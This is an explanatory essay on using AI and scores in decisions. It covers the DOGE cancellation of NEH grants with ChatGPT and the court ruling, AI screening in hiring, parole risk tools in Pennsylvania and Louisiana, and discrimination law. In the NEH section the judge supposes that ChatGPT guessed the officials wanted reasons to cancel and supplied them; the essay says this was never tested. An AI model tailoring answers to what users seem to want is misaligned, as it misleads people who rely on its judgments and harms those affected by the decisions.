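The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Its review process is normally slow. Expert panels review proposals, staff make recommendations, and a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the agency's chair, who decides. In April 2025, officials bypassed nearly all of this process to cancel more than 1,400 existing grants worth over $100 million. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge who heard the grantees' lawsuits, describes the cancellations in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

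In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office set up to cut spending. Neither had experience in government or in judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

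Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. According to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he gave ChatGPT short descriptions of 1,162 grants from a spreadsheet, not the applications themselves. His prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and when a lawyer asked how the model understood the term, he said he didn't know.

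ChatGPT's answer was yes for all of the following grants:

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason, in brief |
|---|---|
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Adds to understanding of Roman history and law |
| Digitizing recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Shares valuable cultural heritage |
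| A whaling museum's new pavilion | Creates an inclusive experience |
| A history of plastics and city building codes | Shows how the industry influenced officials |
| A documentary on the 1873 Colfax Massacre of Black Americans | Covers an event that affected Black civil rights |

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. He may be right, but nobody tested this, and the wording of the prompt could explain many of the answers. Fox had used the words "at all", which meant that even the faintest connection would count. The whaling museum had also used the word "inclusive" in its description.

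A definition of DEI might have saved the Boston Pops recordings, but probably not the Colfax documentary, because Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about it. He said the film counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race." He had objected on similar grounds to a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. Some of the criteria therefore came from the model, which interpreted a term that nobody had defined, while others came from the officials, who disclosed them only when lawyers questioned them. If Fox had been required to write "cancel projects about Black history" in the prompt, he might have recognised the problem with that criterion sooner.

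Congress had also given the NEH a contrary written standard. It told the agency to support work reflecting the culture of minority and tribal communities, among others, and to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions.

Fox combined ChatGPT's results with the staff's ratings to make a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, didn't know anyone had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated reasons showed no connection with DEI, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They also cancelled most of the remaining grants from the Biden years, whether or not they involved DEI. About 40 survived, including the Papers of George Washington. Fox sent the cancellation notices over McDonald's name without telling grantees why officials had chosen their particular projects.

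Virginia Tech brings in another person when a person and the model disagree. At the NEH, staff had already found no connection with DEI in the grants that Fox checked with ChatGPT, so each "yes" contradicted people who knew the agency's work. Someone should then have read the application, but Fox used the model's answer as a reason to cancel the grant. According to McMahon, the government couldn't name one case in which Fox had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed and spared the grant.

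The court learned about the use of ChatGPT only because the grantees sued. The government first produced 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which mentioned generative AI. After the judge ordered the government to search properly, it produced about 3,700 more.

### What the judge decided about the AI

On 7 May 2026, McMahon held that the cancellations were unlawful for three reasons. One was that Congress had given authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE, so the cancellations would still have been unlawful if Fox had read every application himself, without AI.

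She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by taking away grants because of views it disliked. Part of this finding didn't depend on AI either, because officials had treated grants as suspect simply because the Biden administration awarded them, and they could identify those grants by date alone.

For the grants labelled DEI, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) quotes McMahon's reply that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". She treated ChatGPT's answers as the officials' own because they had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the government's argument to a lawyer blaming AI for invented cases in a brief.

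AI mattered most to her third finding, that the government had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She wrote that ChatGPT had classified hundreds of grants as DEI solely because they involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Fox hadn't told the model to avoid using such traits, and he endorsed some of the results under oath. The finding also rested on his searches of the grants for words describing minorities.

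McMahon ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by deliberately singling out ideas they disfavoured, whether or not their classifications made sense. She mocked many of ChatGPT's reasons, but officials would have broken the same rule if they had used a better model that identified exactly the grants they had in mind.

The judge declined jurisdiction over the claim that relying on ChatGPT in this way was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal test for a careless agency decision, so she didn't decide it. The ruling therefore doesn't forbid agencies to use language models in grant review or settle how carefully they must check the results.

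McMahon ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The American Council of Learned Societies has been pursuing a separate appeal over offices and programmes that the agency closed (ACLS, 2026).

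### What funders let AI do

The NEH case is weak evidence about what a careful funder could achieve with AI, because outsiders rather than the agency automated the decision, and they were choosing grants to cancel, not proposals to fund. Funders have generally used AI for smaller tasks.

One of these is finding reviewers. *Nature* reported in 2019 that China's main funder of basic research, the National Natural Science Foundation, was testing software that matched proposals with suitable experts. People still judge the proposals, but when reviewers disagree as much as they did in Norway, the choice of reviewer can decide who gets the money.

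Another use is triage, which removes weak proposals before experts spend time on them. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain piloted this for health research, as Carbonell Cortés and colleagues described in *Data & Policy* in 2024. Models trained on earlier competitions flagged proposals that seemed unlikely to succeed, and people checked the flagged proposals before the foundation removed any.

This screening imitates past decisions, but only for the lowest-ranked proposals, where reviewers may find it easier to agree. The model may rate an unusual proposal as weak because its training data included nothing similar. If the person checking flagged proposals is in a hurry and expects the model to be right, the panel will never see the proposal, and the funder will never learn whether the panel would have liked it. A funder could measure this loss by sending a few flagged proposals to the panel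 anyway, without telling its members which ones they were.

Funders have been much stricter about reviewers who use chatbots on their own. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques, mainly because uploading a proposal breaks confidentiality. Later that year the National Science Foundation told its reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it hadn't approved. The Australian Research Council also banned its reviewers from using generative AI in 2023, after applicants noticed signs of ChatGPT in their reviews. One review contained "Regenerate response", the label on a ChatGPT button, which the reviewer had apparently copied along with the text.

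Confidentiality is a good reason to stop reviewers from pasting proposals into a public chatbot, but it doesn't show that a model would judge the proposals badly. A funder could keep proposals confidential by running a model on its own computers, but it would then have to decide whether the model's judgments were any good.

Comparing the model with a panel would answer only part of that question, because panel scores are unreliable. At the Norwegian health foundation that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, a single review had a reliability of 0.18. Even a model that perfectly predicted the average view of all suitable reviewers would be expected to have a correlation of at most about 0.42 with a single review, which is the square root of the reliability. With the average of the four or five reviews that each application received, the limit would be about 0.71. A model that fell well short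 of perfect agreement with the panel might therefore still be very good.

High agreement between the model and the panel would also be ambiguous, since the model might have learned the panel's preference for safe projects. A funder could learn more by hiding the model's scores from the panel and funding some proposals that only the panel rated highly and some that only the model did. It would have to wait years to compare the results, and someone would have to decide what counted as a good result.

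## What AI screening has done in hiring and parole

A research funder may wait years to learn whether it chose well. A company that hires call-centre staff knows within months who has quit, and a parole board can find out within two or three years who has been rearrested. Hiring and parole therefore offer better evidence on whether people's unwritten judgment improves on a score, although quitting and rearrest leave out much of what employers and parole boards say they are judging.

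### Managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that began giving their hiring managers a score for each applicant. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire on topics such as their technical skills, personality and reasoning. The company that sold the test had checked which answers predicted success at work, so the test was an outcome model. It rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

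The researchers mainly measured how long new workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. The test lengthened the average job by about 25%, even though managers were free to ignore it.

The next question was whether managers made better hires by overruling the test. A manager who hires a yellow applicant over a green one may have noticed something in the interview that the questionnaire missed, or may just have enjoyed talking to the yellow applicant more. If managers overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who did it more often should have hired better workers.

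Suppose a manager has four vacancies, five green applicants and five yellow ones. If she hires three greens and one yellow, she makes two exceptions, because she chose the yellow over two unhired greens. The most she could have made is 4 × 5 = 20, by hiring four yellows and no greens. Her exception rate is therefore 2/20, or 10%. The average in the study was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, hires stayed about 6% less time when the manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Exceptions also seemed to reduce the test's benefit. By the study's estimates, the test increased how long hires stayed by about 25% at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

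The researchers could partly get around the selective labels problem because managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and hired the same person in a later month. Those greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence about reds is clearer. Greens who were first passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the reds did, and yellows stayed 12% longer.

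Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers' exceptions improved output per hour among the 62,427 workers at six of the firms for whom they had that data. This gives little support to the explanation that managers were choosing people who would leave early but work faster.

The data did not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager appeared to have overruled the test. The result held up in groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this was less likely to happen. Managers were not randomly assigned more or less discretion, so the study can't rule out every other difference between them.

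For anyone defending unwritten criteria, a bigger limitation is the kind of job studied. The workers each did one task alone, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them. Someone choosing a colleague for a small team has more to notice and has to work with the person they choose. The paper cites other research in which reviewers' judgments of scientific proposals added useful information beyond applicants' CVs and other measures, so a grant panel shouldn't assume it would do as badly as these managers.

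The finding is also an average. Some exceptions were probably right, and some managers may have been unusually good at spotting good workers. A firm could keep exceptions but limit how many each manager makes, or show managers how long their past hires stayed.

### Giving the interview to AI

Amazon once tried to automate its judgment of job applicants with an experimental tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and that Amazon had abandoned it.

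The largest recent trial automated the interview and left the decision to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the trial, run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, it randomized 67,056 of them, and the main comparison covers 53,660. One group of applicants spoke to a human recruiter, another spoke to an AI voice agent, and a third could choose between them. The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. A human recruiter then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardized test and decided whether to make an offer.

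Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of the applicants they had interviewed themselves and 9.73% of those the AI had interviewed, or about one more offer per hundred applicants. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The extra hires don't seem to have been worse. Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to still be employed a month later. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that hired workers' productivity did not decline.

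About 60% of the company's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. But 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI, and the system had technical trouble in 7% of cases.

Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI covered more topics, and they attribute much of its advantage to consistency. When dozens of recruiters interview in their own ways, some of the differences between applicants' answers come from differences between the recruiters. Goldberg's models of clinicians gained accuracy by removing inconsistency from the judgment, and the voice agent may have removed it earlier, from the questions.

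The trial may also have changed how recruiters judged applicants. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed, but put less weight on those scores and more on the language test when they decided. Recruiters who read or hear an interview instead of conducting it may rely less on whether they got on with the applicant. The trial's design can't separate this effect from that of better questions. An employer that gives interviews to AI but leaves hiring decisions to people should therefore expect those decisions to change somewhat.

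*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested AI interviews with recruiters who had no fixed rule or scoring rubric. The recruiters were shortlisting people for junior technical jobs on micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers also work. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview, but only half were assigned to recruiters who saw the resulting report. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group each came from. Finalists passed this interview 46% of the time when recruiters had seen the report and 29% when they hadn't.

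The sample was small, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications, found a gain of 20 points, but so few applicants reached the final interview that the true gain could be zero. The reports seem to have helped partly by exposing exaggeration. About a fifth of those who finished the AI interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill that the AI judged they lacked. An expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether people had a skill.

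These gains also had a cost for applicants. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and three-quarters of the people invited never completed it.

In both studies, people still judged the applicants. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same 1,019 interviews for US technology jobs. A year later, the researchers looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job, who was employed and how senior they were.

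The recruiters scored applicants differently depending on the time of day, tended to let an applicant's first answer influence how they judged the later ones, and tended to give most people similar scores. The share of women on the AI's shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. But requiring applicants to record their answers with no interviewer present cut the share who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. Women were less likely than men to complete the recorded version, so an employer could lose women whom the AI would have shortlisted.

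An average can also hide problems for particular groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment service. The system treated groups equally overall, but it showed disparities by age and salary and for some combinations of traits. Outsiders can seldom audit a private employer this way, though applicants suing a software vendor in *Mobley v. Workday* may eventually learn how one product works.

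### Whether anyone has measured "fit"

A hiring manager could reply that she was trying to predict who would fit in with her team, while these studies used other definitions of a good choice.

| Study | What counted as a good result |
|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Staying longer in the job; output per hour |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Getting an offer, starting the job and staying a month |
| Aka and colleagues | Passing the final interview |
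| Avery and colleagues | Having a job, and a senior one, a year later |

Of these outcomes, staying longer comes closest to measuring fit. Economists often treat it as a sign that a worker and a job suit each other, and people who get on badly with their colleagues tend to leave. But people also leave a call centre because the bus route changed or a rival pays more. Passing the final interview may partly reflect fit, but only in another manager's opinion. A good career somewhere else suggests that the AI recognized useful general skills, but doesn't show that the applicant would have suited a particular team.

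None of these four studies asked managers to rate fit and then checked whether the ratings were right. An employer could do this fairly cheaply. Before making an offer, the manager would score each finalist for fit, without having to define it. Six months later, colleagues who took no part in the hiring would say how well they worked with the new person. The employer would also have to hire a few people with low scores for comparison.

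Hoffman and colleagues cite a case study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on hiring. A manager who likes rowing may be quite good at predicting that she will enjoy working with another rower, but her employer may still prefer that she choose on other grounds.

Until someone runs such a test, employers have good evidence that managers' overrides do harm in simple jobs done alone, but little evidence either way about teams. A manager who says she can recognize fit may be right, but her employer has little evidence to confirm it.

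### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

Parole boards do have an outcome that nearly everybody agrees is relevant, which is whether a parolee is arrested again. After two parolees in Pennsylvania shot and killed two police officers in 2008, the governor ordered a review of the parole system, and the state later received federal money to develop better forecasts of who would be arrested again. Berk (2016) evaluated the forecasts, which he had helped to develop, in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*.

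The software combined the votes of many decision trees. For each prisoner it predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for some other crime, or no arrest, and it gave the board a low, medium or high rating of that forecast's reliability. State law required board members to use their own discretion in judging a case, so they could give the forecast as much or as little weight as they liked.

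In the second half of 2012, staff had forecasts ready for some hearings but not for others, mostly because of timing. This was close to a random experiment. Among 14,283 prisoners having their first parole review, the board released 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one. Berk considers the difference too small to matter. Staff had also given priority to violent offenders when preparing forecasts, which may explain some of the difference, because the board released violent offenders less often.

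The forecasts could have changed whom the board released without much changing how many. To check, Berk trained a model on the decisions that the board made with forecasts and applied it to prisoners whose forecasts had come too late for the board to use. The model would have refused 17% of the prisoners the board had released and released 48% of those the board had refused. Berk concludes that the forecasts probably changed a substantial number of decisions, but warns readers not to take the figures literally.

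The warning may be too weak. The model correctly predicted only about 70% of the board's decisions, so even if the forecasts had changed nothing, one would expect its mistakes to look like reversals in roughly 30% of cases. That is close to the share of apparent reversals, about 29%.

The board's actual decisions are more informative. The table covers only forecasts of high reliability, and shows the share of prisoners released.

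| Current offence | Forecast | Board didn't have the forecast | Board had the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | Violent arrest | 54% | 39% |
| Nonviolent | Other arrest | 51% | 52% |
| Nonviolent | No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Violent | Violent arrest | 40% | 41% |
| Violent | Other arrest | 47% | 45% |
| Violent | No arrest | 58% | 60% |

Even without the forecasts, the board was more likely to release people the software rated as safe, because the board already used much of the same information. The one large change was for prisoners serving time for a nonviolent offence who were predicted to be violent. The change makes sense, because a board could most easily misjudge these people by looking at their current offence, but chance may account for some of it.

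Berk compared 10,381 people released before and after the board began using the forecasts. After allowing for the general trend over time, the odds of an arrest for a violent crime while on parole, relative to no arrest, fell by 34%, and the odds of an arrest for another crime fell by 19%. Based on the starting rates he gives, the share of parolees arrested for a violent crime would have dropped from 3.6% to about 2.5%, and the share arrested for another crime from 29% to about 25%.

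This second comparison is weaker than the first, because anything else that changed in late 2012 could have affected arrests. Berk knew of no such change but accepts that there may have been one, perhaps in how officers supervised parolees. He also worries that the drop is "too good to be true", since the forecasts seemed to change the board's decisions so little. The effort to introduce the forecasts may also have helped by making board members look harder at the information they already had. The forecasts seem to have done no harm to public safety and may have improved it.

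### How Louisiana's score became a bar to parole

Louisiana also gave its parole board a risk score, then took away the board's power to override it. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed the score, called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica and Verite News that it was meant to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and flood them with services such as addiction counselling and job training.

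Louisiana began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) presents this as a success. The board's previous tool had 13 questions and was right 62% of the time. That was barely better than predicting success for everyone, which would have been right 58% of the time, since about 42% of parolees returned to prison within five years. TIGER drew on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 people who had left Louisiana's prisons, and LSU put its accuracy at 80% or more.

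At that stage, prisoners' lawyers used the score to argue for release, since a low-risk score gave the board a reason to trust someone whose crime looked frightening in the file. Andrew Hundley, sentenced to life for a murder he committed at 15, won parole in 2016 after 19 years in prison, partly because an early TIGER score rated him low risk.

A bad score didn't decide the outcome either. Alonzo Allen was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and the state had twice revoked his parole. TIGER rated him a moderate risk. At his hearing in 2021, the prison warden praised his work on his addictions and said he had kept taking classes even when they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked Allen, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working full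 time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

In 2024 Louisiana abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August that year. For most people already in prison, another new law limited parole to those whom TIGER rated low risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some were already ineligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state used risk scores to rule out so many prisoners automatically.

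Calvin Alexander had the same score as Allen and a similar record. He was 70, nearly blind, in a wheelchair and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, the prison wrote to say he was no longer eligible. One factor against him was that he had broken parole decades earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew.

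Nothing Alexander did in prison could have improved his rating, because TIGER's ratings are based mostly on factors such as a prisoner's crimes, age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and leave out classes, treatment and good behaviour in prison. Prisoners can't easily game such a rating, but Alexander said that people around him had "lost hope in being able to do anything to reduce their time".

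Some of these facts can also act as proxies for poverty or race. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia's law school, pointed out that people from poor areas have had fewer chances to work, and that police have arrested Black people for drug offences more often than white people, though both groups used drugs at about the same rate. The state did not respond to questions about racial bias in the scores.

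TIGER's accuracy figure covers everyone it rates, including the many prisoners who are plainly low risk, so it doesn't settle these objections. Judging the 2024 law requires knowing how many people with a moderate rating would have stayed out of trouble if they had been given a hearing and released. Allen did, but the new law bars parole for anyone in his position, so cases like his can no longer provide that evidence.

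The board still has discretion over the prisoners it is allowed to see. *Parole Decisions* (2024), a policy the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole issued after the law took effect, lists the risk score as one of eight things to consider, along with the prisoner's education, conduct and plans. It says its guidelines do not create "any parole release formula". That is true of the board's decisions at hearings, but a formula now determines which prisoners get a hearing.

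The number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, although supporters of the law said it would clear a backlog of hopeless applications. Under the new rules, the number of people paroled dropped from 32 a month in 2023 to six. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that the governor has since asked for 688 more beds at the state's largest prison. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organization, predicts that the cuts to parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons.

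### Asking chatbots about parole

TIGER and Pennsylvania's software reduce a prisoner to a list of coded facts. A language model could read what the warden said about Allen, so it might take into account some of the information TIGER misses. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences.

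A comparison of this size can detect only large differences. If a model agreed with people in 75% of the 150 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 82%. With 50 cases for each type of offence, the range for one type would be about 63% to 87%. The study appeared online in January 2026, so the models it tested are older than current ones.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases. Their sentences varied much less than those of 123 retired judges. But the researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, and, as in admissions, agreement with people's decisions doesn't show that a model judged well.

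### Advising a board and overruling it

Pennsylvania's parole board used a score to inform its discretion and released about as many people as before, while arrests apparently fell. In Louisiana, where a score replaced part of the board's discretion, releases fell by about four-fifths. These two cases can't establish that scores should always be advisory rather than binding.

Louisiana's law also required a unanimous vote for parole and a longer period without breaking prison rules, and at the same time the governor appointed five new members to the seven-member board. Releases might have fallen sharply even if the board had remained free to ignore TIGER. The cancelled hearings are more direct evidence of the score's effect. The board cancelled at least 70 between August and mid-December 2024 because of prisoners' ratings, though it would probably have refused some of those people parole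 anyway. Pennsylvania never made its forecasts binding, so nobody knows how doing so would have affected arrests there.

Hiring managers did worse the more they overruled their test, but that finding offers only limited support for Louisiana's law. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer. They didn't study a firm that banned exceptions, and going from few to none could remove the ones that managers had good reasons to make.

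Louisiana's rule also works in only one direction, since it stops the board from releasing someone with a moderate score but doesn't make it release anyone with a low one. A state that trusted the score more than its officials would apply it both ways, and might then release more people, as Laqueur and Copus estimated for New York. Because Louisiana limited only the board's discretion to release people, the fall in releases reflects that choice more than any difference in how well models and people judge risk.

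A state could get a clearer answer by giving hearings to a random sample of the prisoners its score would exclude. It could then compare the arrest rate of those the board released with the rate the score had predicted for them. If people like Allen were arrested much less often than predicted, the board would have shown that it could recognize something the score did not capture.

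## Whether automation raises or lowers legal risk

A state that held those hearings would also collect evidence about its own decisions, and prisoners' lawyers could ask for it. Institutions have often avoided creating such evidence by keeping their criteria vague, and American courts have sometimes rewarded them for it. An AI system makes such evidence harder to avoid because it needs data or instructions, and both leave a record.

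### How vagueness protected universities

On 23 June 2003 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about admissions at the University of Michigan. One of them, *Gratz v. Bollinger*, concerned the 150-point scale the university used to choose undergraduates. Applicants from underrepresented minorities automatically got 20 points, while a perfect test score earned 12 and student leadership earned at most 5. The Court struck the system down because, by awarding those 20 points automatically, the university failed to consider each applicant as an individual.

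*Grutter v. Bollinger* concerned the law school, which also favoured minority applicants. Its admissions readers considered race as one factor in a whole file and never gave it a number, and the Court upheld this by five votes to four. Justice Souter, who would have upheld the point system too, objected to a rule under which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball". Admissions offices could easily conclude that they should not write down their weights.

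That protection lasted twenty years. Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard in 2014 and obtained six years of admissions records through discovery, the pre-trial stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. Harvard's readers gave each applicant several ratings, including a "personal rating" for qualities such as kindness and courage. On average, Asian American applicants had better academic ratings than white applicants but worse personal ratings.

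In the Harvard admissions case, the two sides' economists disagreed about whether to hold the personal rating constant when testing for discrimination. Doing so could hide bias in the rating itself, as with the psychologists' risk ratings in California. The trial judge found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans, but the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because Harvard openly considered race. The Court also counted the vagueness of Harvard's goals against it, since courts could not measure goals such as training future leaders.

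Shortly before the 2018 trial, Harvard expanded its written guidance, explicitly telling application readers not to consider race when they assigned the personal rating.

### How discretion protected employers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination in hiring. It allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and that the employer can't adequately justify, even if no one intended the harm.

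Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Fort Worth, Texas, applied for four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. It had no formal criteria and relied on the judgment of white supervisors. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims over subjective judgments like these. It reasoned that otherwise an employer with a discriminatory test could protect itself just by adding an interview.

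But plaintiffs after Watson still had to identify the practice that caused the disparity, and "the managers decide" is hard to challenge in court. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women tried to sue Wal-Mart on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees. The company had let local managers decide pay and promotion largely as they saw fit. The Court held that this was the opposite of a common policy, so the women couldn't bring a single class action. Few people can afford to sue alone over one promotion. After *Dukes*, an employer with thousands of managers using unwritten criteria therefore faced less legal risk, in some ways, than one with a single bad test.

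### What a model changes

If the same employer runs every application through one model, it has a common policy again. Lawyers can also measure the effects more easily, because the model produces a score for every applicant and not just a list of people hired.

Suppose an employer had the same figures as the prejudiced panel in the earlier example and the model trained to imitate it. Federal guidelines from 1978 give a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

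| Who decides | Group A | Group B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced panel | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Model, accepting people at the predicted rates | 47.7% | 39.1% | 82% |
| Model, accepting the top 460 | 54% | 12% | 22% |

The panel fails the test badly, and the model either passes or does much worse, depending on how the employer uses the scores. Even if the model passes, the employer could still face legal risk. With 800 applicants in one group and 200 in the other, the standard deviation of the gap from chance alone would be about 3.9 percentage points. The model's gap of 8.6 points is just over twice that, and courts often treat two standard deviations as a sign that chance isn't the explanation.

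Once applicants show a disparate impact under Title VII, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt an equally good alternative with less disparate impact. An outcome model that predicts job performance gives the employer some evidence that the practice is job-related. An imitation model is harder to defend, because matching past managers' choices doesn't show that those choices were job-related. To defend a prompted model, the employer needs evidence that the instruction describes what the job requires, and it may never have collected any.

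Unlike a manager, a model can also be tested by entering the same applicant twice and changing only details such as sex and race, as at St George's. Applicants' experts can do this with thousands of files if a court gives them access to the system. Applicants can also ask in discovery for the training data, code and prompt, along with staff emails about all three. A company can object that these are trade secrets, but judges often respond by letting only the lawyers and experts see them.

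The results may also help members of majority groups, whom discrimination law has helped less often. Most of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested favoured women or minorities in at least one task, and a man who lost a job because a model favoured women could sue. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs.

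An employer that finds such a disparity can't simply correct it. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, so adding points to one group's scores to equalize acceptance rates would probably break the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates had done well enough. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Employers face much less legal risk if they change a model before anyone relies on its scores.

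### When a proxy is illegal

American law has no single test for proxies. In disparate treatment cases, the decision-maker's reason for using a proxy matters. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before he would have qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension isn't in itself age discrimination, because pension rights depended on years of service. It would have been age discrimination if the company had used pension status as a proxy for age.

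Nobody tells an imitation model why a feature matters, so intent in the ordinary sense is hard to prove. Disparate impact claims don't require that proof because they depend on effects. Some states also regulate proxies explicitly. Illinois forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected traits when they use AI in hiring. California's rules for automated hiring define a proxy by its close correlation with a protected trait, regardless of intent.

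For universities, intent matters more. Suppose a college gives extra weight to applicants who have worked long hours in a family business. If it does this because it considers the work evidence of responsibility, the criterion is very probably lawful. If the college wrote in a memo that it aims to keep the number of Hispanic students up, the same criterion becomes legally risky. In July 2025 guidance, the Justice Department specifically warned recipients of federal money about neutral criteria chosen as substitutes for race. A written record made at the time would therefore help a college with an honest reason but not one with mixed motives.

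### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best test so far of how courts will treat hiring models is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which supplies recruitment software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used the software and was rejected for every one. He sued in February 2023, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case go ahead (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

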